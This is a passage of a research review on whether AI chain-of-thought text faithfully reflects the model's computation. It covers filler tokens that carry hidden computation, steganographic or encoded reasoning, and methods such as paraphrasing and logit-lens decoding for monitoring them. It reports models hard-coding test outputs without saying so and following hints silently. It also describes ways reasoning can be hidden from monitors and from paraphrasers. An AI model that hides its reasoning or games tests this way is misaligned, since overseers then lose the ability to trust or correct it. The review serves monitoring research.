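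So dependence isn't necessary for a text to be a true description. Some may still reserve the word "faithful" for text that also helps to produce the answer, but they will then need another word for the divisibility text, and they can no longer use a failed deletion test to judge whether a text is false. Nobody disputes that dependence is also insufficient. Barez and colleagues themselves note that a text whose steps all affect the answer can leave out other important pathways and so fall short of faithfulness.

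### What readers want from the text

Part of this disagreement remains even after everyone agrees on definitions, because people read reasoning text for different purposes. An engineer repairing a system needs a true description of what it did. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but misclassifies the cyclist as a static sign, while producing text that says there are no obstacles ahead. An engineer who believes the text will look for a fault in detection when the fault is in classification.

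A doctor who wants to check a diagnosis may not need a faithful explanation. Suppose a model copies the diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but supports it with textbook medicine. The doctor can check the argument on its merits, even though it isn't how the model arrived at the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues accept that such an argument has some value but warn that it can lead doctors to trust the model too much, since they can't tell from the argument when the copying will produce a wrong diagnosis.

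An overseer looking for misconduct only needs the text to contain enough of the right information. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes this position in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR asks whether reasoning text contains enough for developers to monitor models in practice, rather than everything relevant to every decision, and its experiments suggest that it might. A text could reveal a harmful plan and still misdescribe how the model solved an equation along the way. But a true text doesn't show that the model needed to write anything in order to act, so an overseer may also care about dependence.

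Some researchers use reasoning text as more than a source of useful hints. In the 2026 version of their survey of 1,000 papers, Barez and colleagues estimate that 18.6% of the papers relied on the text as an account of the model's computation, for example to diagnose errors, and another 3.1% relied on it for safety or deployment. A further 15.2% presented the text to people as an explanation without using it for anything else. The rest made no claim about interpretability or mentioned it only as framing.

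### Faithfulness as the flow of information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a definition that they can apply to any task. They write P for the prompt (the question and anything that comes with it), C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, information relevant to the answer travels from P through C to A. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut straight from P to A. From this they derive three conditions:

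- *Sufficiency*: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who has read the text should have little doubt about the answer.
- *Completeness*: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once someone has read the text, reading the prompt as well tells them almost nothing more about the answer.
- *Necessity*: A depends causally on C, so changing the text changes the answer.

Transcripts are enough to estimate sufficiency and completeness, but necessity requires an experiment. Jia and colleagues argue that the three conditions are logically independent, and that faithful text must therefore meet all of them. A text can be sufficient without being necessary if it matches the answer but doesn't cause it. It can be complete in a trivial way if the answers are uninformative. It can also be necessary but omit something important from the prompt.

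These cases establish most of the claim, but not all of it. Suppose half the numbers in a test are divisible by 5, so the answer starts with one bit of uncertainty, like a fair coin flip.

| What the model does | Uncertainty after reading the text | Uncertainty after reading the text and the prompt | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the correct verdict and gives it as the answer | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
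| Writes "Let me check" and answers correctly | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Writes "Let me check" and answers at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The random guesser's text is complete but not sufficient. The reverse can't happen, because

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≤ H(A | C).

If the text leaves almost no uncertainty, the prompt has almost none left to remove. Sufficiency therefore guarantees completeness, and only necessity is independent of the other two. (The researchers' measurements can still come apart, since they use a separate reference model for sufficiency and the model under test for completeness.)

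The divisibility text meets the conditions of sufficiency and completeness but not necessity. The information-flow account therefore makes dependence part of the definition, as Barez and colleagues do. But none of its conditions requires the text to be true. The manager who quietly raised the marks of people from her old school has a score sheet that determines who gets the job. Once you have seen it, the application forms add nothing, and changing a mark can change the outcome. The sheet meets all three conditions but still hides why the winner won, because her bias affects the result through the marks. Zaman and Srivastava report that in language models, too, a hint the text never mentions can change the answer through its effect on the text.

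Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, come closer to comparing the text with what the model does. They work out which earlier steps each step logically needs, and measure how much the model's choice of each step and of the answer depends on the earlier ones. Dependence on steps that the argument doesn't use counts as unfaithful:

unfaithfulness = dependence beyond the stated support / total dependence

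So more dependence can make a text *less* faithful. For the divisibility text, the total is zero because the model is certain of the answer from the question alone, so the formula gives no result. The formula would also miss the manager's bias, because it measures only what each step takes from earlier steps, not what it takes directly from the question.

### Checking the measures

Jia and colleagues tested whether their measures track faithfulness by comparing two open models on hard science questions with planted hints, using only cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The measure of sufficiency ranked the two models in the same order, as did measures based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small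 changes in the prompt and in the reasoning text.

One measure of necessity compares a model's answer probabilities with and without access to the reasoning text. Of the two models tested, the one that acknowledged hints more often showed less dependence on its reasoning text by this measure. Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is biased. That may be so, but the result could also arise if dependence and disclosure are different things. Two models are too few to tell which explanation is right, because even a worthless measure would rank them correctly half the time, however many questions they answered.

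Their training experiments are better evidence that dependence on reasoning text and faithfulness are connected. They rewarded models for repairing faulty programs so that they passed visible tests, and the models learned to hard-code the expected outputs. After ordinary training, the reasoning text almost never revealed this. Three of four training methods designed to make answers rely more on the text led models to reveal it much more often, while the fourth did no better than ordinary training. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to rely on its text using mathematics problems without hints, then gave it wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a model with ordinary training, but when it did, its text reflected the hint about 90% of the time. The ordinary model's text did so less and less often as training went on. Training a model to rely on its text can evidently make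 the text more revealing, at least about shortcuts as plain as these.

In all these experiments, text counts as faithful if it reveals a known shortcut, so the results don't show how a measure would treat text that accurately describes ordinary reasoning. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes a more direct test. It uses edited models to create pairs of explanations for the same question and answer, one faithful and one unfaithful. A measure's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it rates the faithful explanation higher, so guessing would score 0.5.

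The result of such a test depends on which pairs it includes. If the answer depends on every faithful text and on none of the unfaithful ones, a measure of dependence will get a perfect score without detecting faithfulness. To avoid this, the collection would also need faithful texts that the answer doesn't depend on, like the one about 48,215, and unfaithful texts that it does depend on.

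## Meaningless filler tokens that carry computation

A row of dots is a simple example of text that an answer can depend on even though the text isn't faithful. Some models answer certain questions correctly more often when dots come between the question and the answer than when the models have to answer immediately. The dots are the same for every question, so a reader can't learn from them how the model reached a particular answer. Researchers call such text *filler tokens*, and have also used counting, the alphabet and lists of animals.

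Dots can help because the network runs them through all its layers like any other token, and later positions can use the cached results. The hidden states at a dot's position can carry information about the problem even though the dot carries none.

### How a row of dots computes

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, demonstrate this with a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of numbers and must say whether any three add up to zero, adding each digit separately and dropping the carry, so that 7 + 3 counts as 0. In their example, A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. The answer is yes, because the digits of B, C and D add up to ten in both positions.

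Six dots, one for each pair of numbers, are enough to find this:

1. In one layer, the network adds a different pair at each dot. The six dots now hold 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90.
2. In the next layer, it checks at each dot whether a third number would bring the sum to zero. The dot that holds 83 (B + C) finds 27.
3. At the answer position, it checks whether any dot found a match.

The network performs the six additions in parallel. A list of twelve numbers has 66 pairs and needs 66 dots, but the procedure still has only three stages. Without dots, the network has far fewer positions at which to store the sums.

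Pfau and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on ten million of these puzzles. With lists of six numbers, the models learned the task with or without dots. With lists of twelve, the models with dots got every answer right, while those without dots got only 66% right, which was close to guessing, even though they trained for five times as long.

The researchers then checked whether the hidden states at the dots held the solution. They froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when 60% of them were available. This is roughly what the procedure predicts, because the model had about two dots for every pair. On a version easy enough to solve without dots, 2% of them were enough.

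### Why more dots cannot replace a long chain

Dots let a model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. When the model writes out an intermediate result, the next forward pass can use it from the bottom layer up, but when it writes a dot, the bottom layer receives only a dot, whatever the network has just computed. The four-layer network would therefore fail the twelve-step puzzle even with a thousand dots.

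A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve if their gates can take majority votes and their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Pfau and colleagues explain that this remains true with filler tokens if their number also grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

For example, suppose a circuit with m³ gates can simulate a certain transformer reading m tokens. Adding n² dots to a question of n tokens raises the number of gates needed to (n + n²)³. This grows like n⁶, which is still a fixed power of n, and the circuit's depth doesn't change. If standard conjectures hold, transformers therefore can't solve state tracking or the connection problem with filler, although they can with written reasoning.

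*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a slightly idealised transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem in TC⁰ if it gets enough filler, a question that Pfau and colleagues had left open. The proof extends the idea behind the 3SUM procedure. If a problem asks about combinations of k positions in an input of length n, the transformer can use nᵏ filler tokens and check one combination at each. The paper also shows that looping adds the depth that filler doesn't, and that a model with both can solve the connection problem.

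London and Kanade (2025) prove in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that filler lets transformers with limited numerical precision solve problems they otherwise couldn't. They also prove that filler can't fully replace extra layers, because for any given depth, some deeper transformer can solve problems that the shallower one can't solve even with filler. In their experiments, two-layer transformers given filler learned to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, which they appeared unable to learn without it.

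These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't establish how hard a question of ordinary length a large model can answer with dots in place of reasoning text. DeepSeek V3, a large open model, has about 60 layers, so a chain of four or five steps may fit easily into one pass. The limit is therefore reassuring mainly about very long chains of reasoning.

### From special training to ordinary models

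A network that could compute over dots may never learn to do so. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning text with dots, and the model did no better than when it answered immediately. Pfau and colleagues cite similar results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5.

Pfau and colleagues' small models learned to use dots only from a particular mixture of examples. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71%, no better than without dots. The models succeeded when half the examples contained dots and the other half showed the sum of every pair, a calculation the models can do in parallel using the dots. When the written solutions instead had later steps that depended on the results of earlier ones, as human reasoning usually does, the models got no benefit from dots in eight of nine runs. The researchers expected large language models to start using filler if ordinary text contained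 enough parallel reasoning.

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that when recent models had to solve mathematics problems without written reasoning, they did better if they first got filler tokens or several copies of the problem. They needed no prior training on filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro among the models that benefit. It also reports that in Greenblatt's later tests on questions that combine three facts, using a count to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

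### Tungsten plus carbon

Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while the models computed over filler. One of their questions is "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The model has to recall 74 and 6 and add them to get 80. The prompt starts with five solved examples and an instruction to reply with only the number, followed by the question, the filler and the word "Answer".

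Another task uses small systems of equations with made-up variable names. In one, *bec* is 50, *cad* is 2 × *bec* − 21, and the question asks for 2 × *cad* − 29. The model must compute 100, 79 and 158 to reach 129, and ignore several irrelevant variables. Every number it needs is in the prompt, so it doesn't have to recall any facts.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
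|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 was given slightly easier equations. DeepSeek's net gain on atomic numbers was small, but the counting tokens turned a wrong answer into a right one on about 9% of the questions, so they must also have made it miss many questions it had answered correctly without them.

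The researchers used the *logit lens* to find out what the model computes at the dots. The model's final step turns the last layer's output into token probabilities. The logit lens applies that same step to earlier layers and to positions where the model isn't about to answer. If "74" gets a high probability at some dot, the hidden state there resembles one that would make the model write 74.

When DeepSeek answered correctly, the first atomic number appeared near the start of the filler and the second one later. The first number was clearest at the label "Filler:", which comes before the dots. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered incorrectly, both atomic numbers usually still appeared, but their sum did not.

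The systems of equations allow a comparison between filler and written reasoning. Without filler, the intermediate values appear at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values keep the same layer order but are spread across the dots. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it. The theory predicts this, since dots give a short chain more room without making it longer. Brauer and colleagues caution that they compared the patterns by eye and on a single task.

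A value can be present in a hidden state without the model using it. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers moved cached states from one question to another. For example, the model might process both "tungsten plus carbon" and "iridium plus carbon", whose answer is 77 + 6 = 83. The experimenter would then replace the cached states at the dots of the tungsten question with those from the iridium question and leave everything else unchanged. If the model uses the cached states at the dots to answer, 83 should become more likely.

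With 50 dots, transplanting the filler positions between pairs like these raised the other question's answer from 88th to 18th place among the possible next tokens. Most of the effect came from 12 of the 53 filler positions, where the logit lens had most often shown the first atomic number. Transplanting only those 12 moved the answer up by 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 moved it up by 12.

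The model switched completely to the other answer in only 7% of these pairs, in 13% of those with a single recalled fact and 100 dots, and in 6% of the systems of equations. In the equations, the transplant changed the answer 35% of the time, but mostly to a third number. The hidden states at the dots clearly influence the answer but don't determine it alone, perhaps because the model can still attend to the original question.

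### Reading the hidden values

The researchers found 74 with the logit lens partly because they knew to look for it. An overseer wouldn't know what to look for, so Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that starts from only the hidden states. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network, subtracts what is common to all questions, adds up the scores, and keeps the 50 highest-ranking tokens. Another language model is given this list, without the question or the answer, and guesses which numbers or names the first model was working with.

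The better of two such judges had the right values among its top two guesses in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. These figures cover only questions the first model answered correctly. Without a judge, the right values were among the two highest-ranking tokens of the relevant type in 35% to 85% of cases.

The gap is widest for DeepSeek's sums of atomic numbers, where the judge raises the rate from 35% to 82%. The list also contains words, such as the names of elements, that help the judge pick out the right numbers. When the researchers removed all the words, the judge's rate fell to 36%. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the judge still named both correct numbers 39% of the time, presumably by working them out from the element names. Using the names is legitimate because they come from the hidden states too, but the 82% partly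 measures the judge's knowledge of chemistry. The systems of equations offer no such clues. There the procedure found the main intermediate value 82% of the time without a judge, and adding one made almost no difference.

Researchers can therefore sometimes read computation over dots from a model's hidden states even when the text doesn't show it. But outsiders don't have access to the hidden states of closed models such as Claude or GPT. The hidden values were single numbers or names, and Brauer and colleagues expect that a goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to find. They didn't test models that were trying to hide anything.

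A model can also write the filler itself. The researchers showed Kimi K2.5, a newer model trained to reason in text, examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It wrote the filler in 927 of 1,300 attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 29% without filler, 39% with 25 dots and 46% when it counted to 25.

### When extra computation may not be the cause

Filler may also improve answers for reasons other than computation at the extra positions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and 17 types of filler on multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating expressions with five to seven operations, and counting the variables in a short program. It found gains of up to 13 percentage points. The table shows the results for five of the models when the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100 and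 the prompt included ten solved examples.

| Model | Expressions, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appears to gain 30 points on the expressions, but this figure is unreliable. The model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction to answer directly, and the researchers discarded those attempts. It probably did this more often on hard problems, so the remaining problems were easier. With Opus 4.5, the researchers could prevent written reasoning by writing the start of the answer for the model.

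For some models, the choice of filler makes a large difference, so the number of extra positions is not all that matters. Random numbers and the digits of pi made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt contained no solved examples, but better when it contained ten. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of its multiplications right with ten examples and no filler. Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, while a list of animals reduced it to zero. After the animals, the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers. The list had changed how the model interpreted the task, so the drop does not measure how well it can compute over filler.

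A more direct test blocks attention. Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from drawing on anything before them, including the question. Nothing computed at those positions could then have been about the two numbers to be multiplied. Yet the benefit remained:

| Condition (no solved examples) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3% |
| Counting tokens | 60.9% |
| Counting tokens that cannot see the question | 60.7% |

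They suggest that filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or may help by moving the answer to a later position. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that long runs of punctuation *before* a question improve reasoning, although tokens there can't draw on the question either. The paper traces the effect to a shift in the activity of the network's first layer, and reproduces the improvement by changing that activity directly, without extra tokens.

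Such effects are unlikely to explain the larger gains. In Brauer and colleagues' experiments, filler placed before the question gave no benefit. Baherwani and colleagues found that repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on multiplication by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. We would expect this difference if the model uses the filler to work on the question. The transplants are stronger evidence because they shifted answers toward the particular numbers they carried. A gain from filler does not by itself prove hidden reasoning, but there is independent evidence of it for DeepSeek V3.

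Filler can also support a second calculation alongside the main one. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to write "N/A" if the product was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products that the model answered with "N/A" from 33.5% to 44.5%, without making its other multiplications less accurate. It made no significant difference with two harder rules. The result is modest, because a product is odd only if both numbers are, which is easy to check. The filler looked the same whether or not the model had made the check.

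### Which tests filler passes

Filler passes the deletion test. DeepSeek V3's accuracy at solving systems of equations halves without the dots, which shows dependence as clearly as many real reasoning texts do. Filler can also pass the truncation test, because the accuracy gain grows with the number of tokens up to a point. But a row of dots doesn't describe how to solve a system of equations, so passing these tests isn't evidence that a text is faithful.

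Replacing the filler with other filler should show whether its content matters. On the task with one recalled fact, dots, counting and the alphabet all raised DeepSeek's accuracy to about 72%. The gain therefore depends on the presence of filler tokens but not on their particular content.

A tester who tries only one replacement in the substitution test could easily conclude, wrongly, that the original tokens contained something important. When Brauer and colleagues scrambled the order of the numbers or letters, accuracy was about 10 points lower than when they were in order. Scrambled numbers carry no less information about the problem, but they seem to disrupt the model. Replacing Fibonacci numbers with animals would have changed nearly all of Qwen3.5-397B's correct answers. It is safer to try several kinds of filler and check that the model still answers in the usual format. If even one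 kind preserves the answers, the original wording wasn't necessary.

The same test can expose ordinary-looking text that only fills a space. In one of their training experiments, Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write about one maths problem and then solve another. Its accuracy on the second problem was 96.5%, and fell to 94.4% when they deleted the text about the first. Replacing that text with a single random token fully restored the accuracy. The model had come to depend on having something in that position, regardless of its content.

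Pfau and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which a model writes a plausible argument while computing something unrelated at the same positions. Readers could mistake such an argument for an explanation, which they wouldn't do with dots. None of these experiments shows that models do this in practice, and Baherwani and colleagues say they have not yet tested natural reasoning text as filler. They found that filler helps much less than written reasoning on the same problems, and that further training of Qwen3-235B produced no lasting benefit from filler. For now, a model that needs a long written solution is unlikely to solve the problem with dots instead.

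## Encoded reasoning that the answer depends on

Dots show that an answer can depend on having some text, whatever it contains. With most written solutions, the answer depends on the content too. Even then, a person who reads the same tokens may not be able to follow the reasoning, because a model could write notes that it can use but its readers can't understand. Researchers call this *encoded reasoning*.

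### From the bottleneck to unreadable text

Take a shell game with five cups. A ball starts under one of them, a long series of moves rearranges the cups, and the model has to say where the ball ends up. The case for readable reasoning then goes like this:

1. If standard conjectures hold and the series is long enough, the model can't follow it in a single forward pass, so it has to write down intermediate results.
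2. The text must therefore carry the ball's position from one stage to the next. With five possible positions, that takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.
3. A person can read the position in the text.

The third step doesn't follow from the other two. "Cup three" passes the ball's location to the next forward pass, but any other token would work too if the model wrote and read it consistently. The bottleneck determines how much information has to pass through the text, but it doesn't determine the language that information is written in.

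A high score on a deletion test can't show that a transcript is readable. Suppose a model reasons in clear English, and a program sits between the model and its transcript. The program replaces each word of reasoning the model writes with another word from a fixed list, then changes it back whenever the model reads it. The model computes exactly what it did before, so it gives the same answers, and deleting a step lowers its accuracy by the same amount. The encoded transcript therefore gets the same score as the English one, even though it is gibberish.

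Most reasoning text is readable because models keep writing the way they first learned to. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) points out that models first learn from human writing, and that later training often penalizes them for straying far from what they learned there. They also have to write final answers that people understand, which makes a second language for reasoning inefficient. But later training mostly rewards correct answers, and typically doesn't reward readable reasoning.

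### Three kinds of unreadable text

Schulz distinguishes three kinds of encoded reasoning with two questions about the reader.

| Kind | Does she notice something she can't follow? | Would she understand if the model spelled it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift into unfamiliar language | Yes | Yes |
| Concealment in ordinary-looking text | No | Yes or no |
| Concepts foreign to the reader | Yes or no | No |

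The kinds can overlap, since a model could conceal reasoning that nobody would understand anyway.

Drift may already have begun. Schulz cites evaluations in which OpenAI's o3 used familiar words in unusual ways, and *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) mentions a report that GPT-5's reasoning contained words like "marinade" for no clear reason. Under Schulz's criteria for forecasting questions on the subject, however, strange words count as encoded reasoning only if the model does worse without them.

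Reasoning text that uses foreign concepts would be harder to deal with. Schulz compares reading it to a layperson reading a proof in abstract mathematics for the first time, when the words may be familiar but understanding them takes years of study. He expects this problem only in very capable models.

Text in a drifted language, or about foreign concepts, may still be faithful. If the shopkeeper had multiplied 4,738 by 692 in a private shorthand, her working would be a true record of how she got the product, although nobody else could use it. Concealment is different because the ordinary meaning of the text misdescribes the reasoning, so concealment is the clearest case of an answer that depends on unfaithful text.

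### Evidence that answers can depend on a code

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested whether a small open model that reasoned in a simple code used that reasoning to reach its answers. The model had to follow a coin through a series of flips and say which side ended up on top. It got 98% of 320 problems right. The researchers then made its reasoning begin with the same coded step in every problem, and accuracy fell to 55% or 56%, depending on the step. When they supplied the same opening without the coded part, accuracy stayed at 98%.

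If heads and tails are equally common, a fixed first step is right in about half the problems. A model that continued from whatever was in its text would therefore get about half of them right, which is close to what happened. The answer clearly depended on the code. But the code hid the reasoning only from a filter that searched for particular words, and a person who had the question could probably have decoded it.

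Hiding reasoning from a careful reader appears to be much harder. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, compared three abilities:

- hiding a given message in ordinary-looking text;
- reasoning in a format that is openly illegible;
- reasoning inside text that looks like an answer to some other question.

Models learned the first two readily. On most tasks they learned the third only with the most direct form of training, and even then it took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as learning to hide a message. For several combinations of model and task, the training never succeeded within the researchers' budget.

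When models failed, they got the first few hidden steps right, and then their accuracy fell to chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those early steps internally and then wrote down the results, without using the text to calculate them. The bottleneck would lead us to expect this, because a few steps fit into one forward pass and a long series doesn't. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that the full skill is hard because in a single pass the model must recover the last hidden value, calculate the next one, hide it, and still write a sensible sentence about something else.

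The exception was one narrow, repetitive type of task, on which models did learn to reason inside innocuous text. GPT-5.5 got 92% of the hidden calculations right this way. It scored 46% when it had to answer without them, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers also corrupted one hidden value in the text of models they had trained successfully. Beyond the first three or four steps, none of these models returned to the correct values. Most carried the error forward, and the others produced values that fitted neither the correct calculation nor the corrupted one. Schulz and colleagues call this good but not conclusive evidence that the models reasoned through the hidden text.

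So an answer can depend on text whose apparent subject has nothing to do with the calculation. It is unclear how likely this is in practice. The researchers set out to produce the behaviour, and nobody has yet observed it in a production model. However, they gave the strongest training mainly to models below the frontier, and a larger model sometimes succeeded where a smaller one had failed.

### Liu and colleagues' three scores

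An overseer who suspects a code needs a test that treats coded and ordinary text differently. Liu and colleagues designed their third score, *paraphrasability*, for this purpose. Another model rewords the reasoning text while keeping its meaning and length. If *p* is the probability of the answer after the original text and *p′* its probability after the reworded text, the score is

(log *p′* − log *p*) / −(log *p′* + log *p*).

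A score near zero means the wording hardly matters. The score is negative if rewording makes the answer less likely, so a drop from 90% to 60% gives −0.66.

Necessity is positive when the model needs the text at all, and substantivity when it needs that text's particular content. Together the three scores should give each fault its own signature:

| Reasoning text | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
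|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Unrelated to the question | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Written with the answer already known | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

To test these predictions, Liu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, to produce each kind of text. They used three tasks: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of zeros and ones alternate, calculating dates, and measuring the largest connected area in a grid. These tasks require written reasoning, at least for the similar-sized model the researchers tested, which solved between 15% and 18% of the problems without reasoning text and over 92% with it.

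The researchers compared each faulty version with the original model by dividing the difference between their average scores by the spread of individual scores. Each fault showed up most clearly in the score meant to detect it:

- *Necessity* fell in the version that already knew the answer. This was an easy test, because the answer stayed in the prompt when the researchers removed the reasoning.
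- *Substantivity* fell in the version that wrote about an unrelated task, since other unrelated text served it about as well.
- *Paraphrasability* fell in the encoded version. The effect was clearest early in training and later weakened, most visibly on the grid task.

Because the signal fades, Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should measure the scores throughout training, not only in the finished model. They also had trouble training the encoded and unrelated versions without losing accuracy, which may have distorted some of the scores.

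The paraphrase signal was also small. In a check with different rewording models and settings, the encoded version's average score ranged from −0.020 to −0.048. A drop from 90% to 89% would give a score of about −0.048. The standard deviation was 0.058, so if individual scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of the encoded texts would score above zero. Averaging over many questions could still reveal a code, but a single text's score is weak evidence either way.

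Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even good results on all three scores wouldn't establish faithfulness. In their comparison, they also assume that the original model's reasoning is healthy, which nobody can verify.

### What a paraphrase test shows and what it misses

The paraphrase test can detect some codes that deletion tests can't. A model asked to reword the gibberish transcript from the thought experiment couldn't preserve a meaning it didn't recognise, so the answer would probably change. If an answer stays the same after thorough rewording, it probably doesn't depend on a code in the exact wording.

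Sheffield and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which a paraphraser rewords the whole text after every step or every few steps, and the model has to continue from the reworded text. Rewording only a finished solution is a weaker test, because by then the model may already have used the code and written the result in plain words.

A drop in performance doesn't prove that there was a code, since rewording can also damage ordinary reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to compare 100 texts with their paraphrases in each of three subjects. GPT-5.1 judged the reasoning equivalent in 98% of cases in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. In mathematics and logic, paraphrases sometimes lost subtle points in long derivations, so these losses alone could explain a small drop on hard logic problems. Unfamiliar wording may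 also hurt a model that has never had to continue from a paraphrase. Sheffield and colleagues note that the system card for Anthropic's Mythos suggests current models tolerate some kinds of rewording after training for it.

An answer that stays the same after paraphrasing also doesn't prove that the reasoning contained no code, because a paraphraser may copy a strange word it doesn't understand and so preserve the code. Schulz cites an experiment in which two models, after enough training, passed hidden information through a paraphraser meant to stop them. He suggests training a model without a paraphraser and adding one only when the model is in use, so that the model can't adapt to it. If performance holds up, that gives some assurance that the reasoning isn't encoded. If training without a paraphraser leads to encoded reasoning, developers could train with one paraphraser and deploy with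 a very different one.

Foreign concepts may also pass the test, because a paraphraser can restate a proof that its readers can't follow. Rewording can't restore what the text leaves out. If someone replaced "experience" with "track record" on the manager's score sheet, the same applicant would win, and the sheet would still omit her old school.

### Decoding from the hidden states

When a model's text is unreadable, its hidden states may still show what the text means. Fang and Marks tested this on a 70-billion-parameter open model that reasoned in a simple code and gave its final answers in English. They asked it 50 questions about state capitals. In one, the model had to name the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, which required identifying Sally Ride and then California. The model gave the right capital 72% of the time.

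The researchers decoded the reasoning without using the key:

1. They applied the logit lens at each position in the coded text, took the most likely token, and dropped repetitions.
2. A small language model turned the resulting fragments into readable English.
3. A larger model compared this reconstruction with the true text, which the researchers could recover because they knew the code, and graded the similarity from 0 to 10.

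The English meaning was clearest in the intermediate-to-late layers and peaked around layer 58, where reconstructions scored much higher than at layer 40. Averaging over neighbouring layers hardly helped, but keeping only tokens with high logit lens scores improved the result significantly. For a question about the US president in 1905, the remaining fragments included "Roosevelt was born New York City" and "capital Albany", so even the unpolished version showed how the model reached its answer.

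The small language model may have filled in parts of the finished paragraphs from its own knowledge. Given "Roosevelt" and "capital", it could guess much of the rest, just as the judge in Brauer and colleagues' experiments could work out atomic numbers from the names of elements. The fragments are therefore better evidence than the finished paragraphs.

Fang and Marks also searched for particular concepts. They recorded the model's internal activity for a name such as "Sally Ride" in plain English and looked for similar activity during the coded reasoning. The similarity peaked where the coded text mentioned that person. An overseer could search for a specific danger this way, but only if she already knew which concept to look for.

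The code in this experiment corresponded closely to English, and the researchers warn that their light training may have left the model's English representations largely intact. A code that developed over long training might correspond less closely, and the logit lens might then return only fragments that readers can't interpret. Reconstructions would also be harder to check. Fang and Marks could compare theirs with the true text, but an overseer facing an unknown code would have to tell an accurate translation from a merely plausible one without it.

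## Necessary reasoning text that leaves out what shaped the answer

Reasoning text can leave out a factor that decided the answer even when it is in plain English and means exactly what it appears to mean. The manager, for example, couldn't have ranked thirty applicants without her score sheet, but she could favour people from her old school without working anything out, so she never had to write that preference down. Researchers disagree about whether language models also leave out such factors when they need the text to reach an answer, because the best-known omissions come from questions that the models could probably have answered without writing anything.

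### The case for trusting text that the model needs

Experiments with misleading prompts have found these omissions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) steered models with features of the prompt, such as the order of the answer options, that the reasoning text didn't mention. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted hints in multiple-choice questions and found that newer models, trained to reason at length, also followed hints without saying so.

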